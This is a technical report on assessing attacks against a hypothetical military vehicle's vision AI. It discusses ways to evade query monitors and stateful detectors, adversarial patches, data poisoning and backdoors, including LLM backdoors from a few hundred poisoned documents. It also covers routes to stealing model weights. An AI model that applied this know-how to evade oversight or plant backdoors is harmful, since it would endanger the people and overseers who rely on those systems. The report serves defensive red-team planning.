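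PRADA reached the 99.3% recall in the last row by flagging almost every query, so it no longer distinguished attack queries from other traffic. When 1% of the traffic belongs to the attack, flagging every query gives 100% recall but only 1% precision. Hiding in other traffic does slow the attacker, however, because keeping 2,500 attack queries to 1% of the traffic requires about 250,000 queries in total. At 30 queries a second, that takes a little over two hours, but under a limit of 10,000 a day across all clients it would take 25 days.

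The evidence is narrower than the military setting suggests. The target was a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the clients were simulated, and the only defence was PRADA, which dates from 2018. The results show how well PRADA detected the queries but don't cover how closely the copies matched the original. An enemy would also need many identities on a military network, which access controls should make difficult. Still, judging clients separately is a real weakness, and vehicles could have a similar one. If an enemy tries one odd object on each of 20 vehicles, no single log will look suspicious, and only someone who compares the logs could see the pattern.

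### Limits and monitoring as defences

A limit on queries has to be very low to stop current attacks on classifiers. Liu and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on more than half of the pictures with only 50 queries. Limits are also hard to apply to a vehicle's perception model, because it has to process every frame. Enemies have few chances to query such a model because they rarely encounter the vehicle, but an enemy who captures one no longer faces that limit.

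Defenders can also make the model's answers less useful to an attacker. Javeri and colleagues alter the returned scores to steer the attacker in the wrong direction without changing the winning label. On one ImageNet model, this reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 98% to 34%. The defense does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels, because those stay the same.

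Monitoring relies on attackers often submitting many similar inputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to spot these sequences, and also introduced a way to evade such a defence. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that a typical detector compares each new query with all the stored ones, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close.

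*Blacklight* (2020) criticised the 2019 detector for catching only a small share of an attack's queries, which left it open to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Its own detector cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) described attacks in which the attacker first learns how the detector behaves and then adjusts the queries to avoid it. These attacks raised the success rate against Blacklight and similar detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

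*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports the strongest recent results in favour of monitoring. Its detector looks for similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores are related over time, as they would be if the attacker chose each query based on earlier answers. It caught all the attack sequences, including ones from Feng's method, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. The attacks listed in the paper are older than Liu and colleagues' method.

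The second check is meant to keep the detector from flagging ordinary video as an attack, since successive frames from a surveillance camera are very similar. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of harmless frames to be independent of one another. That may be reasonable for a fixed camera, but as the imaginary vehicle approaches a rock, the score for "rock" will probably rise steadily from frame to frame. The detector would need testing on driving footage before use in a vehicle.

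Monitoring also requires the defender to see the queries. MITRE notes that a black-box attacker may be using an interface that the victim is watching. An attacker who has an identical commercial system can query that instead, without the victim seeing.

### Query-budget curves and tests of monitoring

According to the HEART library's documentation, the number of queries is the critical measure of a black-box evasion attack. The most useful way to report it is a query-budget curve, which shows the success rate for each number of queries allowed. The table of label-only attacks above gives such a curve as numbers.

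An average can be badly misleading without the curve. In a test on small pictures, Javeri and colleagues' defence cut the attack success rate from 99% to 31%. The average length of a successful attack also fell, from 112 queries to 11, which on its own would suggest that the defence had made attacks easier. The average fell because the defence had stopped the attacks on difficult pictures, leaving only the easy ones to be counted.

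The red team also has to state what it counts. For attacks that use scores, *GRAPE* (2026) counts one query each time the model returns scores for a candidate picture, and it counts a failed attack as the full budget of 2,000 queries. Some papers count attack steps instead, and a SimBA step can take two queries. For the imaginary vehicle, the horizontal axis should probably show encounters or hours of driving. Repeat runs to average out noise should count as well, since an enemy would also have to make them.

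A separate test should establish whether monitoring detects the attack. The red team mixes its queries with ordinary use without telling the operators when, and the organisers record when the first alarm sounds and when somebody acts on it. They should also count false alarms during a similar period without an attack. Schwarzer and colleagues' results are a good reason to repeat the test with the queries spread over several accounts or vehicles.

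The organisers can then read the result off the curve. An attack that performs like Liu and colleagues' succeeds on 55% of pictures if the operators cut it off at the 50th query. If the alarm sounds at the 50th query but nobody acts until the 1,000th, the attack succeeds on 97.5% and the monitoring has made no difference.

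## Hidden-box assessment with neither knowledge nor queries

Query monitoring cannot detect an attacker who makes no queries. He also gets no answers to learn from, so he cannot tell whether the attack he has prepared works until the vehicle arrives. An enemy would be in this position if he knew that the imaginary ground vehicle existed but had never captured one or learned what software it runs.

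### What the attacker still has

Press releases, contract notices and demonstration videos may show him which sensors the vehicle carries and what sort of ground it can cross. He can photograph the terrain to get images similar to those the vehicle's camera will capture, and he can download general-purpose vision models. He can also guess some of the categories the perception software uses, since any off-road vehicle has to recognise things like rocks and trees.

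The attacker gets no feedback from the target. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which describes an attack on text classifiers, applies this restriction strictly. Its attacker sees none of the target's outputs and gets one attempt with one altered sentence. An enemy beside a track may get a few attempts if several vehicles pass, but probably not many.

DARPA's exercises may give the red team more than hidden-box access. DARPA told bidders that the red team would get general information about the system before a test, including its AI infrastructure, and might also get a surrogate system to practise on. A team that has practised on a close copy of the system no longer has only hidden-box access, even if the test plan calls the assessment hidden-box.

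### Larger changes in place of knowledge

Suppose a hidden-box attacker guesses the signs of the weights in the simple detector with 10,000 inputs, and is right 51% of the time. If he changes every input by 0.01, the score shifts by only 0.02, compared with 1.0 for an attacker with full knowledge. To shift the score by 1.0, he has to change every input by 0.5, which is 50 times as much.

Attacks made without knowledge of the system tend to be conspicuous, because the attacker can't target changes to the input well and has to make them larger to compensate. If the inputs are pixels that run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), nobody would notice a change of 0.01, but a change of 0.5 turns a mid-grey pixel black or white.

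The attacker also can't tell whether his guesses are 51% right or 49% right. At 49%, the same large pattern raises the score by 1.0, making the detector more confident. But changes this large can work by luck alone. If he picks the direction of each change at random, the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.5 × √10,000 = 0.5, up or down. The object's score is 0.5, so a random pattern hides it about 16% of the time. If he tries ten random patterns, the chance that at least one works is about 82%.

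An attack doesn't always have to be inconspicuous to work. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* argues that visible attacks are of limited use because people notice them at once and can correct the error. That applies to pictures that an operator reviews, but nobody approves the vehicle's individual steering decisions, so a garish board beside the track could cause a detour before anyone looks at it. DARPA told bidders that it would vary how stealthy the attacks were in each exercise.

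### Attacks from a handful of pictures

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) described what they believed was the first practical attack for this setting. Their attacker has at most 20 pictures from two categories, too few to train an ordinary classifier, which would memorise the pictures instead of learning what distinguishes the categories.

An attacker with neither knowledge of the target system nor queries to it can train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a picture and then builds a new one from the compressed version. Suppose he has ten pictures of rocks and ten of bushes. He chooses one of each as a prototype and trains the network to produce the rock prototype from any rock picture and the bush prototype from any bush picture, so it has to learn the difference between rocks and bushes. He then uses the network's gradient to find a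 change to a rock picture that moves the output away from the rock prototype and towards the bush prototype.

Li and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and eight public classifiers, changing no pixel by more than 10% of its range. The best version, which used 20 pairs of prototypes, reduced average accuracy to 31%. Attacks from an ordinary surrogate classifier trained on the same 20 pictures left accuracy at 81%. A surrogate trained on 1.2 million pictures, the same ones used to train the targets, left it at 36%. The new attack's advantage over the large surrogate probably comes from a final step, designed to improve transfer, that the attack from the large surrogate seems to have lacked.

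They also attacked a celebrity recognition service run by the company Clarifai, using ten face pictures to prepare each attack:

| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy after attack, surrogate trained on 10 faces | Accuracy after attack, surrogate trained on millions of faces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 14% |
| 8% | 34% | 22% |

Without an attack, the service identified every picture correctly. The better surrogate made a clear difference at the smaller limit but almost none at the larger one. This is consistent with the simple detector, where a large enough change makes up for poor knowledge.

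The 2022 lightweight attack uses more pictures but only part of a network. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* reports that the early layers of vision networks, which pick out low-level features, are much the same whether the network learned from a few pictures or from millions. The attacker therefore trains a classifier on the pictures he has and ignores its later layers.

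Let φ(*x*) be the values that the early layers compute from a picture *x*. The attacker picks a guide picture *x*_g from another category and looks for an altered picture *x*′, within the limit on pixel changes, whose early values resemble the guide's. His surrogate's early layers are only roughly right, so the search allows for the worst error within a set size:

minimise over *x*′: max over Δ, Δ_g of *d*(φ(*x*_g + Δ_g), φ(*x*′ + Δ))

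*d* measures how different two sets of values are, and Δ and Δ_g are small disturbances that represent the surrogate's errors. The table shows the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 attacked pictures, again with a 10% limit.

| What the attacker used | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 67% |
| 1,000 pictures, whole network | 50% |
| 1,000 pictures, early layers | 27% |
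| 1,000 pictures, early layers, allowing for errors | 17% |
| All 1.2 million training pictures, same search method | 14% |
| All 1.2 million training pictures, best search method | 10% |

The paper emphasises that its attack comes within about 3 percentage points of one that uses all the training data. Against the best search method, the gap is nearly 8 points.

The paper also claims to outperform the 2020 attack, which it lists as leaving classifiers at 29% accuracy. That comparison is doubtful because both attacks removed roughly 50 percentage points from different starting accuracies. The individual results behind the 29% are almost digit for digit those that Li and colleagues had published, and their classifiers evidently started higher, since even an attack that barely worked left the same seven architectures at 80%.

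The lightweight attack also reduced accuracy to 16% when its surrogate was trained on a different picture collection, so an enemy with footage of a different hillside might still be able to use it. But both this attack and the 2020 one alter a stored picture, so the attacker needs the exact image that the target will classify. Even if he photographs the track, he can't know in advance the exact frames that the vehicle's camera will record.

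### One pattern for many models

A universal pattern avoids that problem because the attacker designs it to work on most pictures. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, a method that needs neither the target's training data nor any queries, though the attacker must know the target's list of labels. It uses CLIP, a public model trained on billions of captioned pictures, which can score how well a picture matches any phrase. The attacker adds one pattern to many public pictures, applies random shifts and rotations, and adjusts the pattern until CLIP scores all of them as closer to a chosen label, such as "hen".

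The study also shows how much earlier methods depended on a surrogate trained on the target's data. The table gives the average share of ImageNet pictures that the target models labeled with the attacker's chosen label.

| Method | Surrogate trained on the targets' data | CLIP as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 41% | 9% |
| FFT | 65% | 11% |
| CGNC | 67% | 28% |
| UnivIntruder | Not tested | 70% |

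The 70% success rate required changing pixels by up to about 13%. In a separate test on small pictures, the success rate was 96% at that limit, 93% at 9% and 71% at 6%. Ten volunteers shown altered pictures could mostly see the pattern at 13%, but at 6% they saw none in about two-thirds of the pictures. Xu and colleagues then used the 6% limit against image search services run by Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. They submitted 100 pictures by hand and report success rates of up to 84%.

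These results come close to the hidden-box setting but still favour the attacker. For the ImageNet targets, the public pictures came from the rest of ImageNet, so they probably resembled the training data more than an enemy's pictures would. The pattern also covers the whole picture, whereas an enemy in the field can put one on an object but not on the sky and ground around it.

In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue that most published transfer tests help the attacker without saying so, because the surrogate and target share training data or categories. They downloaded about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google and trained their own surrogates on some of them. The categories they attacked included tanks, lorries and police vans. The attack reduced the targets' accuracy by about 21 percentage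 points with one surrogate trained on only two categories, and by 61 points with four surrogates trained on 14 categories. When surrogates and targets shared both data and categories, the reductions were 58–72 points. The usual tests therefore overstate the danger, but an attacker who collects his own pictures and trains several varied surrogates can achieve most of the same reduction in accuracy.

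Jalwana and colleagues also conclude that models with fewer categories are inherently more robust, but their evidence for this is weak. If true, it would help a vehicle that only has to tell passable ground from impassable. Their two-category models lost 31 points of accuracy under attack, compared with about 50 for models with 25 categories. However, the two-category models started at about 92% accuracy, and guessing between two equally common categories is right half the time. Reducing such a model to guesswork would therefore lower its accuracy by only 42 points, compared with nearly 80 for a 25-category model.

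Some methods do not need a surrogate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, report a pattern that requires no model, dataset or training and fooled ten well-known ImageNet models 98% of the time on average. A random pattern of the same strength might also cause many errors, so it is essential to test one as a control.

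Patches come closer to what an enemy could place in a scene. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches designed on two detectors at once that also substantially degraded performance on detectors and datasets not used in the design. In one of its physical tests, the researchers printed pictures that already contained the patch and photographed the prints, which is easier for the attacker than a real road. A high success rate for a reusable patch may not come from a hidden-box test. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists a well-known 2017 patch that succeeded 93% of the time when printed and viewed from a metre away, but its designers had used the gradients of known models.

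### Decoys and camouflage as baselines

A hidden-box attacker may not need to compute anything. Armies used decoys and camouflage long before machine learning, and a net over a vehicle or a wood-and-canvas dummy requires no knowledge of the enemy's software. These methods should serve as baselines for computed attacks. In RAND's tests, plain static disrupted speaker recognition more than a calculated attack did, and in Woo and Lee's tests, a patch of random pixels caused most of the loss in average precision.

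For the imaginary vehicle, a red team could compare three boards of the same size in the same place: one plain, one with a random pattern and one with the computed pattern. Suppose the vehicle averages 18 km/h with no board, 17 with the plain one, 16.5 with the random one and 16 with the computed one. The computed pattern accounts for only 0.5 of the 2 km/h that the vehicle lost. The defender has to fix the vehicle's general tendency to slow down for unfamiliar objects, because making it resistant to adversarial patterns would recover little of the lost speed.

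The team also has to distinguish AI failures from correct responses to real obstacles. If someone fells a tree across the track and the vehicle stops, the perception software has worked correctly. If the vehicle stops for painted cloth that it could safely drive over, the software has made an error, and the cloth has produced an AI attack effect in DARPA's sense. The organisers therefore need to establish beforehand what the vehicle can physically cross.

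A convincing decoy vehicle could fool the operator as well as the detector. The Fort Knox operator saw a cropped image of each detection, and an abstract computed pattern on a board would probably look suspicious to him. A score that counts only errors the operator fails to catch might therefore rank the decoy above a pattern that fools the model more often.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

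Researchers have also tried attacks on complete products that they couldn't inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving, and claims that this was the first successful attack of its kind. The result shows that such attacks are possible, but not how common the weakness is.

When Wang and colleagues tested attacks on commercial cars, only two of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car worked. They reproduced three published attacks, computed each on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried the printed results on stop signs and 25 mph signs. The four cars were popular models from 2023 and 2024. Not every car recognised both signs, which limited the number of combinations. They drove each combination three times, on the roof of a car park in afternoon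 sun, at no more than 5 mph.

The two combinations that worked did so in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. The original papers' results poorly predicted which attack would succeed. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 90%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 19%, produced one of the two successes.

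To test their explanation that the cars remember signs, Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still acted as if the sign were there. Let *x* be the chance that an attack works during one stretch of the approach, and *m* the number of stretches long enough for the car to store a detection. If the stretches are independent, then

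chance of hiding a real sign = *x*ᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

With *x* = 0.4 and *m* = 3, hiding a sign works 6% of the time and creating a false one works 78% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version to outdoor measurements on public detectors. For the three hiding attacks, average transfer success fell from 39% to 13%. Allowing for memory cut even the white-box success rates of two of these attacks to below 7%. One published method that can do both had an estimated transfer rate of 12% for hiding a stop sign and 64% for making a false one appear.

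Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember signs. Differences in the detectors probably matter too.

The calculation suggests that a hidden-box attacker would do better against the imaginary vehicle by creating false obstacles than by hiding real ones, provided the vehicle's map keeps an obstacle once the software has detected it. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so their 6.7% figure doesn't show how those cars would react to false signs. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

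### Why a failure says less than a success

A successful hidden-box attack is strong evidence of danger, because if a team with no inside knowledge and no queries can stop the vehicle, an enemy who knows more can do the same. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety, because the enemy may have better surrogate models, a captured vehicle or more attempts.

A success can tell the developers much more than a failure, as an invented example shows. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a well-informed enemy could stop their vehicle. A hidden-box team would succeed 10% of the time if the vehicle is vulnerable, and 1% of the time, through luck or a mistake in the test, if it isn't. A success raises the probability that the vehicle is vulnerable from 50% to 91%, while a failure lowers it only to 48%. If the team could succeed 80% of the time against a vulnerable vehicle, a failure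 would lower the probability to 17%. The significance of a failure therefore depends on how likely the team was to succeed against a vulnerable vehicle, which the organisers seldom know.

The average attack success rate of 6.7% in the commercial car tests understates the risk to the vulnerable car. Two of the six attacks on that car's stop-sign recognition worked every time, and an enemy who tried all six would have found them. The failures on the other cars are less conclusive than they look, because an attack that works in 30% of runs still fails three times in a row about a third of the time.

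A successful attack needs checking too. The organisers should confirm that the team had no inside knowledge, that the vehicle performs normally without the attack, and that the attack works again on a fresh run. They should also record how many attacks the team tried, since one success in 200 attempts may be luck.

Defenders of hidden-box testing can reasonably argue that failed attacks are informative, because only this level tests the full difficulty of a real attack. The enemy has to guess how the system works, build an attack that works despite weather and distance, put it in the right place and succeed without practice on the target. White-box tests skip the first of these steps and often the others. If a capable team fails at this level after a serious effort, the developers have learned something about an enemy who meets the vehicle for the first time. DARPA also wants attacks that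 are "generic", meaning usable against a variety of systems, and a team that has studied one target in detail can't easily show that its attack would work on others.

The reply is convincing for that enemy, but only as long as he stays ignorant of the system. A failed hidden-box test is more useful alongside a white-box test of the same vehicle, in the same place and with the same limits on what the team may put there. If both teams fail, the obstacle may be the physical difficulty of the attack, as it was for RAND's patches above 100 feet. If only the hidden-box team fails, secrecy is probably protecting the vehicle, and the developers should plan for the enemy capturing one.

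## How an attacker gains more access

An access level describes what an attacker has at one moment, and an enemy with months to prepare will work to gain more. An enemy who captures a vehicle may go from hidden box to nearly white box in a few days. DARPA's exercises account for this by giving the red team no passwords or model weights at the start, so the team has to gain any access it uses.

### Eight points of attack

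One of Bastian's slides shows a typical system as a pipeline from the sensors, through the data store and the developers' computers, to the model in the field. The slide marks eight points where an enemy could attack but doesn't link them to access levels. The last column below is an estimate of the level of access to the imaginary vehicle that an enemy would gain by attacking each point.

| Point of attack | What the attacker changes or learns | Access level that follows |
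|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrange the environment to poison training data | Puts scenery of his choice into the developers' recordings | Still hidden box, though he knows what some of the training data shows |
| 2. Manipulate a sensor directly | Changes what it records, and may learn its type and settings | Grey box for the sensor, hidden box for the model |
| 3. Corrupt the feed from sensors to data store | Changes recordings on the way, and may copy them | Grey box if he copies enough |
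| 4. Enter the database | Changes images and labels, and can probably copy both | Grey box, with training data |
| 5. Manipulate the model directly | Changes the weights, and can usually read them | White box, or close to it |
| 6. Degrade the feed to the running model | Changes or blocks live inputs, and may learn their format | Grey box for the preprocessing, or black box if he also sees the outputs |
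| 7. Probe the model | Learns about the model or its training data from its answers | Black box at first, then grey box |
| 8. Place a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch | Changes what the cameras see, and learns at most how the vehicle reacts | No change |

Only the seventh point is purely about learning, while the others involve changing something. But an intruder who can change a file can usually read it too, so an attack meant to do damage often also improves the attacker's knowledge. The points are numbered along the path of the data, and a campaign may follow a different order. An enemy might begin by probing a captured vehicle, never touch the database, and finish by placing a patch beside the track.

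### The AI kill chain

DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain, meaning a series of steps that uses one or more methods of attack to produce an AI attack effect. It groups the methods under the acronym PACE. The examples come from the solicitation for Bastian's programme:

- **Physical** means change the scene, for instance with a patch on glare-resistant material.
- **Adversarial AI** means are the calculations that work out which change will make the model err.
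- **Cyber** means reach the data, the model or the sensors through computer networks, to alter them or to copy information.
- **Electronic warfare** uses directed energy, such as radio or light, to disturb what the sensors record.

A kill chain against the imaginary vehicle could use all four. An intruder copies some of the developers' terrain footage. The enemy trains a surrogate on it and computes a pattern. Soldiers set up the printed pattern beside the track, and a transmitter disturbs the radar so that the vehicle relies more on its cameras. If each step works 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 24% of the time. If the enemy skips the intrusion and trains the surrogate on public pictures instead, the chance rises to 34%, but the pattern will probably be weaker.

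DARPA's scope rules allow the theft of a model's weights by cyber means if it is meant to improve a later attack on the AI, even though the theft itself does not slow the vehicle. Using AI to help with an ordinary hack is out of scope, and so is steering the vehicle directly.

A real enemy won't stay within that boundary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI, so we can't tell from the results of DARPA's programme how often an enemy would choose to attack the AI.

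Sinha and colleagues also cite a review showing that researchers rarely study the whole chain. None of its 69 papers on cyber red teams mentioned an attack on an AI component. All 99 of its papers on AI red teams did, but none reported the earlier stages, such as scanning a system for weaknesses and breaking in. This fits Bastian's claim that nobody had yet combined all four PACE methods into kill chains.

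### How a backdoor works

Points 1, 3, 4 and 5 all let an attacker influence what the model learns. The attacker can use this influence to plant a backdoor that stays hidden until the trigger appears in the model's input.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to some training pictures and changes their labels. For example, he might add a yellow square to pictures of rocks and label them "passable". The developers train the model on these along with thousands of correctly labelled pictures. The model learns to recognise rocks, but also that a yellow square means passable ground.

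The simple detector with 10,000 inputs shows why accuracy tests miss poisoned training. If the detector has one more input that is 0 in every ordinary picture, that input's weight has no effect on ordinary tests, so poisoned training can set it to −1 without changing the measured accuracy. If the enemy later shows the detector an object with a trigger that raises this input to 1, the score falls by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the detector misses the object. A white-box attacker gets the same shift by changing all 10,000 original inputs, but the enemy here doesn't need to know any of their weights.

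How strongly the model learns the trigger depends on what else the attacker controls. Let *ρ* be the share of the training data that he has poisoned, *L*ₚ the average loss on that data and *L*꜀ the average loss on the clean data. Ordinary training minimises

*ρ* · *L*ₚ + (1 − *ρ*) · *L*꜀

If 1% of the training data is poisoned, the clean data counts 99 times as much as the poisoned data. An attacker who can only add data has to accept this weighting or add more poisoned data. An attacker who also controls the training can weight the clean and poisoned data as they like, or train on them separately.

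A backdoor's trigger can be an everyday object, such as the mug that *DETOUR* (2026) uses against object detectors. During training, the attacker inserts pictures of the mug at different angles, positions and sizes so that the backdoor also works from new viewpoints. A mug would also look less suspicious to an operator than a computed pattern.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoned documents have less effect in a larger training set. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models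 to write normally until the trigger appeared.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, but the effect was about as strong in both. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

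If the same held for images, collecting more clean footage would not protect the imaginary vehicle. Its camera takes 250 pictures in 25 seconds, but those pictures would be nearly identical, and the enemy could not label them without getting into the database. Making a model produce gibberish is also simpler than making it miss a particular kind of object.

Models that handle images have generally needed a larger share of poisoned data. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tests models that take both pictures and text, some image triggers worked poorly when 1% of the data was poisoned but reliably at about 5%. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports success above 90% on a robot-control model with 10% of the data poisoned. Because these figures are shares rather than counts, they don't directly contradict Souly and colleagues, but they are a reason not to assume that 250 pictures would be enough.

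The closest evidence for a vehicle comes from *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks meant to make three object detectors miss objects carrying a trigger. On two of the detectors, earlier attacks that changed only the training data succeeded 29–44% of the time. The paper's own attack, which also changes the training procedure by penalising the model for confidently recognising an object with the trigger, succeeded 97–98% of the time.

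The paper concludes that poisoned data alone is unreliable, even in much larger amounts. That is too sweeping for the third detector, DINO, where one of the data-only attacks succeeded 98% of the time, as often as the paper's own attack. However, the data-only attack reduced DINO's average precision on clean pictures from 50% to 42%, and the paper's own attack reduced it to 44%. Developers who knew what precision to expect might notice either drop.

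The attacker's control over training also explains why the attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs so little poisoned data. The attack makes a robot arm carry out a different task from the one its user requested. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, it succeeded 86% of the time in one set of simulated tests, while two earlier methods succeeded 8% and 15% of the time. The attacker has full knowledge of the model and does the fine-tuning himself, updating one set of weights on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones. The earlier methods' results are probably a better guide to what an attacker could achieve if he could only slip data into a store.

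### Why the box names don't cover poisoning

The four access levels describe what an attacker can find out about a system, but an attacker who poisons training data may need to know very little. *CBV* (2026) describes one who publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for developers to use it. He is dangerous because developers will train on his data, even though he knows nothing about their model and has no other influence over the training. The paper calls this a black-box attack, but he can't query the model either, so his knowledge is at the hidden-box level.

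Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attacker, who could only add text to the models' pretraining data, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The backdoor survived three later stages of training on clean data and worked best in the largest of the three models. NIST's description of backdoors assumes that an attacker has to control the inputs to present the trigger. But some of the triggers in this study occur naturally in the target's surroundings, so the victim can present them instead.

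Extra knowledge may not help a poisoner much. In *State Backdoor*, the attacker designs the trigger on a surrogate model, and changing the surrogate altered the success rate by less than five percentage points. In evasion, by contrast, the choice of surrogate can decide whether an attack works.

A threat model should therefore list separately what the attacker can change. For the imaginary vehicle, this could be the scenery, the stored data, the training process or the weights.

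A red team also has to consider whether the defenders would notice a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a backdoor-detection programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its teams settled on two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, which is fast but works best on small models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It needs more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

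Both have weaknesses. Detectors tuned to one kind of model often failed on another, and some raised false alarms over models that nobody had tampered with. Those models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an enemy could exploit much like a planted trigger. Removing a backdoor without harming the model, and being sure it is gone, is still an unsolved problem.

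### Routes out of the hidden box

An enemy can learn a lot about a system by reasoning about what it must do. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame about a swarm of drones guarding a base. The red team, which didn't know the design, worked out five functions that any such drone needs, such as avoiding obstacles and remembering what to report. The blue team's design included all five. The red team then listed the reconnaissance it would need to find out what it still didn't know.

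The red team proposed 21 attacks, 11 of which the blue team had not anticipated. Ten were at least partly successful, though the teams seem to have judged this on paper. One of the ten would use ambiguous signals to draw a drone off its route, which requires no knowledge of the model's weights. The teams concluded that only a practical test could show whether an adversarial patch would work.

**Captured hardware.** Both teams in the wargame listed losing a drone to the enemy as a hazard. An enemy who captures a drone can query its model immediately, and can also get the weights if they can bypass whatever protects them. There seems to be no public record of an enemy taking a model's weights from a captured military system, but an army that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret.

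**Insiders.** Reese and colleagues list several civilian cases, most of them allegations. In 2019, Tesla accused former engineers of taking source code for its driver-assistance system to a Chinese company. In 2024, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Google employee on charges of stealing AI trade secrets. Stolen code or designs would give an enemy grey-box access, and stolen weights would give white-box access. The Chinese company ByteDance accused an intern of sabotaging the training of its models, so a junior employee may be able to change a model as well as copy it.

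**Suppliers.** Some large public datasets are spread over many web addresses, and researchers showed that anyone who buys an expired address can replace the pictures stored there. The security company Wiz found flaws in AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face that exposed customers' private models or related files. Wiz reported the flaws, but an enemy who found them first might have been able to read and alter a model. Reese and colleagues know of no hidden triggers in use outside research, but criminals have uploaded models that contain ordinary malicious code, which is a cruder attack on the same supply chain.

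**Public base models.** An attacker can gain access without stealing anything if the developers announce which public model they started from. Every enemy who reads the announcement moves from hidden box to grey box. Sinha and colleagues point out that people who release an open model face adversaries with full white-box access and can't repair its flaws afterwards. Fine-tuning a private copy gives the developers only partial protection.

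An enemy needs only one of these routes to work. If theft, capture and a leak each have a 20% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%.

### Expected loss across access levels

A defender can combine test results at different levels into one figure. Let *Lᵢ* be the share of its speed that the vehicle loses to an attacker at level *i*, and *pᵢ* the chance that the enemy is at that level when he attacks. The expected loss is the sum of *pᵢ* · *Lᵢ* over the four levels. The numbers here are invented:

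| Level | Speed lost | Chance before announcement | Contribution | Chance after announcement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box | 60% | 5% | 3 points | 5% | 3 points |
| Grey box | 40% | 25% | 10 points | 55% | 22 points |
| Black box | 30% | 10% | 3 points | 10% | 3 points |
| Hidden box | 10% | 60% | 6 points | 30% | 3 points |
| **Expected loss** | | | **22%** | | **31%** |

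Before the developers announce which public base model they used, the expected loss of speed is 22%. White-box attacks do by far the most damage when they happen, but they are unlikely, so they contribute only 3 of those 22 percentage points. The announcement moves 30 percentage points of probability from hidden box to grey box, which raises the expected loss to 31% without any change to the vehicle. For a vehicle that normally averages 18 km/h, the expected speed under attack falls from about 14.0 to 12.4 km/h.

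The figure can help developers decide whether to train their own model from scratch. Suppose this would keep the expected loss at 22% but make the vehicle 2% slower on every run. The base model does extra harm only when the enemy attacks, so training from scratch is better only if the enemy attacks on more than about one run in five.

The average loss of 22% can also mislead, because it doesn't match any single attack in the table and one theft could expose the whole fleet to a 60% loss at once. A commander who needs at least half of his vehicles' normal speed should care more about the 5% chance of that loss than about the average. The table also leaves out what the enemy can write to. Moving 2 percentage points of probability from the hidden-box row to a backdoor that cuts speed by 80% would raise the average loss by 1.4 points.

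The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Tests can measure speed losses, but no test can show whether an enemy has already copied the weights. The known insider cases are only the ones that were noticed, so they give a minimum count. No hidden triggers have been found outside research, but this is only mildly reassuring because the detectors are unreliable.

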